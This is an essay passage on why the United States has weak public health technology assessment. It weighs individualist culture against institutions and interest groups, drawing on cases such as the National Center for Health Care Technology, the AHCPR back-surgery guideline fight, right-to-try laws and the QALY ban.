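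Robert Kagan's *Adversarial Legalism* (2001) describes how Americans use courts to settle questions that Europeans more often leave to officials. In the 1990s, one such question was whether insurers should pay for high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to pay, and other insurers became more willing to cover the treatment. More than 30,000 American women had it. Trials recruited slowly because women could get the treatment without joining one, and most of the results reported in 1999 showed no gain in survival. Kagan sees culture as only part of the reason for relying on courts. In his view, Americans want government to do a great deal to protect them but divide its power among so many bodies that people turn to the courts instead.

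In *National Styles of Regulation* (1986), David Vogel found that British environmental officials negotiated with companies while American officials relied on strict rules and prosecution, yet the two countries protected the environment about equally well. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), he found that American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than Europe's until about 1990, after which Europe's were often stricter. A slowly changing culture can't easily explain this reversal.

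Distrust can increase regulation. Greer, in *Why Can't We Have Nice Things*, suggests that people regulate those they do not trust, citing France as an example. *Regulation and Distrust* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2010) found that people wanted more regulation in countries where they trusted one another less, even if they thought their government was corrupt. The United States has also accepted strong state authority over medicines. It has required companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it since 1962, six years before Britain passed a comparable law.

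### Measuring individualism

The best-known measure of individualism comes from Geert Hofstede, who analysed questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries had completed around 1970. In 2011 the Pew Research Center asked a more political question, whether it is more important that people are free to pursue their goals without state interference or that the state makes sure nobody is in need.

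| | Hofstede's individualism score | Chose freedom from interference (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 58% |
| Australia | 90 | not surveyed |
| Britain | 89 | 38% |
| France | 71 | 36% |
| Germany | 67 | 36% |
| Spain | 51 | 30% |

The claim fails by Hofstede's measure, because Britain and Australia are almost as individualist as the United States, yet Britain has NICE and Australia has its joint replacement registry. It looks more plausible by Pew's measure, on which Britain is much closer to the rest of Europe.

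Neither measure fits the purpose well. Hofstede asked about work, including how much people valued free time and independence in their jobs, and the IBM staff he surveyed were not typical of their countries. Pew's question concerns help for the needy, and someone who opposes welfare may still want an official to test pacemakers. National averages also hide sharp disagreement among Americans about the role of the state.

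### The National Center for Health Care Technology

In 1978 the US Congress created the National Center for Health Care Technology to fund research on medical technology, publish findings and advise Medicare on what to cover. A council of 18 outside experts advised the center, which *Revival?* (Ollendorf, 2023) describes as a public-private partnership.

The centre was tiny. Blumenthal (1983), in *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology*, reports that Congress authorised $73 million over three years but provided only $7.8 million. Even so, the centre clearly influenced decisions. It answered more than 70 requests from Medicare, advised against coverage in about 40% of its opinions, and had its advice followed in virtually every case. Outside estimates of the savings from some of these decisions ranged from $100 million to several billion dollars, which is too wide a range to be very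 useful.

It also made enemies.

| Opponent | Stated objection | What the opponent stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association (AMA) | Only the profession can judge whether treatments work | Doctors' control over their practice |
| Device makers' association | Poor assessments could stifle innovation and ruin small companies | Sales |
| Staff at the National Institutes of Health | The centre duplicated their work | Money and control over research |
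| Reagan administration | Government should spend and regulate less | A symbolic victory over regulation |

Ideology did have an influence. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, reportedly called the centre and its supporters "latter-day Luddites". But President Carter's budget office had already cut the centre's funding requests, and the centre's rivals within government did not object to government as such. The device makers were also less hostile in private. Their officials accepted that Medicare would make coverage decisions anyway, and thought the centre had made the process better and more open.

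Congress renewed the centre's legal authority in 1981 but gave it no money, so it closed that October. Medicare still needed advice, and a smaller, less visible unit soon took over the work. According to *Editorial introduction*, Congress also gave the centre's successor authority to fund a council of health professionals, insurers, consumers, employers and manufacturers. That council came closer to joint oversight than the centre had, but it did not last either.

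The AMA began its own technology assessment programme in 1982. Luce and Cohen (2009), in *Health technology assessment in the United States*, describe several others run by insurers, hospitals and professional societies, and report that these private efforts met none of the backlash that federal ones did. Doctors and companies seem to have objected less to assessment than to the government doing it. This partly fits the individualist explanation, but private reports also threatened fewer people's incomes because they did not decide what Medicare would pay for.

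### The back surgeons' campaign

In 1989 Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which wrote guidelines for doctors and funded university teams to find out which treatments worked. One team reviewed the research on lower back pain. It found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and found that complications were common. A guideline panel of 23 people, four of them surgeons, then recommended non-surgical treatment for most acute back problems, according to slides from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute.

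The North American Spine Society attacked the review's methods and warned that insurers might use it to limit operations. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, founded the Center for Patient Advocacy to lobby against the agency. In *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research*, Gray, Gusmano and Collins (2003) traced how the campaign reached Congress. They report, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, that Kahanovitz won over several House members through personal contacts. One of these members employed one of his patients. Sofamor Danek, which made the screws used in many fusions, went to court to stop the guideline.

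In 1995 the House voted to eliminate the agency's funding. The Senate restored funding after other professional societies lobbied for the agency, but its budget was still cut by a quarter according to the Kaiser slides, or by half according to Managed Care (1999), a trade magazine. The agency stopped writing guidelines. In 1999 Congress renewed it with overwhelming support and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy" from the name.

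Money explains much of the surgeons' campaign. The screws added about $13,000 to the cost of an operation. If the guideline had prevented a hypothetical 20,000 operations a year, the screw makers would have lost $260 million in sales, while the average American household would have saved about $2.60 on screws. The makers and surgeons therefore had far more reason than households to write to Congress. Two years earlier, cataract surgeons had attacked another of the agency's studies, but they stopped when its data helped them rebut claims that they operated too often.

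The surgeons' task was easier because the agency's opponents, according to the blog Health Policy Exchange (2013), associated it with President Clinton's failed health plan. The name Kahanovitz chose for his group suggests how individualist ideas can help an interest group, since a campaign for patients' freedom to have surgery is more appealing than one for surgeons' fees.

That year Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 750 studies since 1972. Its health staff had pioneered methods that European HTA bodies adopted. The closure is weaker evidence for the role of culture, because the office advised Congress on subjects from climate change to weapons and had no regulatory role. The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA* reports that Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House, led the push to close it. The new Republican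 majority wanted to show that it could cut budgets, and the office cost $22 million a year. Some conservatives had also long considered it biased towards liberals, according to the history site Bunk.

But Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment, and praised its work in Congress the day before it closed (Houghton, 1995, *In Memoriam*). Congress later rebuilt some of that capacity in its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the agency set up a new office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140 (Sargent, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*).

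### Limits on cost-effectiveness

In the 1980s, Medicare proposed a rule to consider cost-effectiveness when deciding what to cover, but never adopted it. During the 2009 debate on President Obama's health reform, opponents warned that a national board like NICE would let officials ration care. The 2010 law created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) to compare treatments, but banned it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care. It also banned Medicare from using one to decide coverage.

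Drug makers had an obvious interest in the ban, but disability groups objected to QALYs on moral grounds. A treatment that adds ten years of life yields 10 QALYs for someone in full health, but only 7 for someone with a disability that researchers rate at 0.7 of full health. A payer willing to spend $100,000 per QALY would therefore pay up to $1 million to treat the first person and $700,000 to treat the second. This objection is about equality as much as personal choice. It does not rule out every cost-effectiveness analysis, because other measures value added years equally.

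Germany's HTA institute also rejects QALYs. *Does the approach to economic evaluation in health care depend on culture* (Torbica, Tarricone and Drummond, 2017) connects this to the protection of human dignity in Germany's constitution and to a health insurance system without a fixed national budget. Few people would call German health insurance individualist, so the American ban on QALYs is poor evidence of an individualist culture.

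Organizations outside government also do a good deal of cost-effectiveness analysis in the United States. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit founded in 2006, publishes reports that insurers use when they negotiate drug prices. *Around the World in HTAs* (Sampson and Ollendorf, 2024) reports that insurers also make their own assessments, largely in private. Resistance to public rationing may therefore have left Americans with a form of rationing they can't inspect.

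### Right-to-try laws

Right-to-try laws let people with life-threatening illnesses take drugs that the FDA has not approved. The Goldwater Institute, a think tank that promoted the laws, wanted to end the government's role in this personal decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. About 40 states passed such laws before Congress passed a federal one in 2018.

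When the federal right-to-try law passed, seriously ill patients could already get unapproved drugs through the FDA's expanded access programme. The law is for people who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial, and the drug must have completed an early safety trial. It differs from expanded access mainly in who has to agree.

| | Right to try | Expanded access for one patient |
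|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Patient, doctor and company | Patient, doctor, company, FDA and ethics reviewer |
| Reported use | At most 21 products, May 2018 to 2024 | 17,806 authorised requests, fiscal years 2019 to 2023 |

The first figure is the sum of the annual counts in the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, so it may include the same product more than once. The second comes from FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). They are not directly comparable because the FDA publishes the number of right-to-try products but not the number of patients who received them. But in a survey of 238 cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and only 14% had tried to use right to try.

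The FDA authorised about 99% of requests and turned down 158 in five years. Companies refuse far more often, and neither route requires them to supply a drug. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said they want the FDA involved. The agency has seen confidential results from other patients and can ask for a safer treatment plan. A company that hopes to sell a drug also has little reason to avoid the regulator that must approve it.

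In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, Singer (2026) supports the principle but agrees that the law has failed. He blames the FDA's remaining power over final approval, which makes companies afraid that a bad outcome will count against their drug. He has also said that the campaign made expanded access better known and pushed the FDA to simplify its application.

By the Goldwater Institute's count, eighteen states have since gone further and now have laws on individualised treatments, such as a gene therapy designed for one patient. The original laws excluded these treatments because they can't go through an ordinary early trial. New Hampshire passed its law in August 2025 (City of Rochester, NH, *Governor Ayotte Signs Law Expanding Right to Try in New Hampshire*, 2025). West Virginia and Oklahoma followed in 2026, and two Republicans introduced a federal bill that June.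 In *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments*, the Goldwater Institute's Lopez (2026) told Kentucky legislators that people should not have to beg the federal government for permission to save their own lives.

The best-known individualised treatment did not need such a law. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing therapy that university and company scientists had designed for his rare liver disease. The FDA reviewed the application in a week. But the case attracted unusual expertise and attention, and other families might wait longer.

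Montana no longer limits its programme to people who are dying. In September 2026 it cleared its first therapy, which combines sound with an antihistamine for hearing loss, according to Reason's *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments* (2026). The case for skipping the usual evidence is weaker for this therapy, because people with hearing loss can usually wait for a trial.

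Right-to-try laws are popular. Nearly 80% of Arizona voters supported their state's law in 2014, according to *Congressman Biggs Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act*, from the congressman's office. Individualism may be one reason, but voters also give up nothing by supporting these laws, and few people want to deny hope to a dying patient. The laws have had much less effect on doctors and companies, most of whom still choose the route with more oversight.

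### Institutions and organised interests

Ellen Immergut offers a different explanation in *Health Politics* (1992), which compares health insurance reforms in France, Sweden and Switzerland. Doctors opposed major reforms in all three countries, but their success depended on the points at which they could block a law, which Immergut calls veto points. Sweden's government passed its reforms because it could rely on its majority in parliament. Swiss opponents could force a referendum, and used this power to stop or weaken reforms. French doctors had allies in parliament who could block reform until the 1958 constitution strengthened the executive.

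In *It's the Institutions, Stupid!* (1995), Sven Steinmo and Jon Watts similarly argue that national health insurance kept failing in the United States because the country's institutions divide power and give opponents many chances to block a bill, even when polls show public support.

Veto points should also make an existing agency hard to abolish, unless it needs new money every year. If the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to fund it, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing in any year, the agency has a 21% chance of lasting ten years. With only one such veto point, the chance would be 60%. The real odds are better because the three bargain with one another, as they did over the guidelines agency in 1995. But the National Center closed because it had no budget, even though the law still allowed it to exist.

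In 2010, Congress gave PCORI its own fund, paid for partly by a fee on health plans, and in 2019 renewed it for ten years. American culture probably changed little between 1981 and 2019, yet PCORI survived. This is fairly strong evidence that funding rules matter, although they did not prevent limits on what PCORI could recommend.

Interest groups lobby everywhere, and their success depends on institutions as well as political culture. In 1999 NICE advised against the flu drug Relenza, and its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, warned that it might move its operations abroad. The health secretary backed NICE. The government's secure majority allowed it to take that risk, but it could also count on public loyalty to a health service with a shared budget, and that loyalty is arguably part of Britain's culture.

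Individualism can also strengthen joint oversight. AIDS activists demanded the right to choose their own risks, and American patients now vote on FDA drug committees. PCORI's board reserves seats for patients as well as for doctors, insurers and manufacturers. Torbica and colleagues compared the HTA bodies of Europe's five largest countries and found that Britain's, NICE, was the most open to outsiders. Britain also scores highest of the five on Hofstede's individualism scale. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison provides no evidence that individualism keeps patients out.

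On the evidence so far, whether an American body survived seems to have depended more on institutions and money than on culture. Culture may have had more influence on the form these bodies took, by favouring private assessors, seats for patients and bans on anything that looks like rationing.

### How to separate culture from institutions

A fair test of culture's influence needs people with different cultures who live under the same institutions. Switzerland allows this comparison because some of its cantons contain both French and German speakers. *The Demand for Social Insurance: Does Culture Matter?* (Beatrix Eugster and colleagues, 2011) compared communities on either side of the language border and found that French, Italian and Romansh speakers supported expanding social insurance more than their German-speaking neighbours.

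*Rugged Individualism and Collective (In)action During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Samuel Bazzi and colleagues, 2021) similarly compared American counties. People in counties that had spent longer on the frontier of settlement, where individualism became stronger, practiced less social distancing and wore masks less. Both studies suggest that culture can matter when institutions are the same.

There does not seem to be an equivalent study of health technology. Torbica and colleagues come closest, but the countries they compare differ in insurance and administrative tradition as well as culture.

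American states could provide a better test. Since 2003, groups of states have shared the cost of the Drug Effectiveness Review Project, a university programme that compares similar drugs for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Researchers could check whether more individualist states were less likely to join, after allowing for their budgets and the party in power. Early members included Idaho and Wyoming, two of the most conservative states, so saving money may matter more than culture.

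The opposite test is to hold culture roughly constant and change the institution. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs its own hospitals, uses HTA when it buys technology. Since 2006, Washington State has had a committee of clinicians that considers cost-effectiveness and makes binding coverage decisions for state health programmes. Both work in the country that closed the National Center. But veterans' doctors are government employees, and Washington's voters are more liberal than average, so neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the institution.

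### The individualist case against joint oversight

Individualists have serious objections to joint oversight, whatever role their ideas played in these cases. One is that it weakens accountability. Voters can remove a president who appoints a bad FDA commissioner, but they can't remove the board of a professional society. Bodies that share a decision can also blame each other for mistakes.

Another objection is that a single standard overrides differences between people. The FDA's obesity survey found that some patients would accept much greater risks than others. Singer argues that the FDA asks what risks regulators will tolerate on patients' behalf, when it should ask what risks patients will accept. He would replace its power to block drugs with competing certifiers, who would publish their assessments and leave the decision to patients and doctors.

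Joint oversight can also become a cartel, which was the fear behind the attack on CHAI in 2025. In North Carolina, practising dentists controlled the state board that regulated dentistry. When beauticians began to whiten teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the board, because people who profited from the market controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise them.

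The AMA tried part of Singer's alternative. From 1905 it tested medicines and gave approved products a seal. It ended the seal programme in 1955, and its income from drug advertising then rose sharply. Certifiers also need money, and CHAI's laboratories found few people willing to pay for tests that nobody required.

After the 1962 law, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review drugs the agency had cleared for safety alone. Panels of outside experts judged whether the drugs worked. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, which suggests that doctors and patients often can't tell for themselves whether a drug works. The review was also a large-scale example of joint oversight in the United States, where people supposedly resist it.

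The argument about cartels is harder to answer, because people with relevant expertise often have a stake in the result. The Supreme Court's test offers a practical safeguard. A hospital coalition or professional society could recommend standards for medical AI, but an official with no financial interest would review the substance of each standard and could reject it before it became binding. A start-up excluded by the standard would have somewhere to appeal, and voters would know who was responsible.
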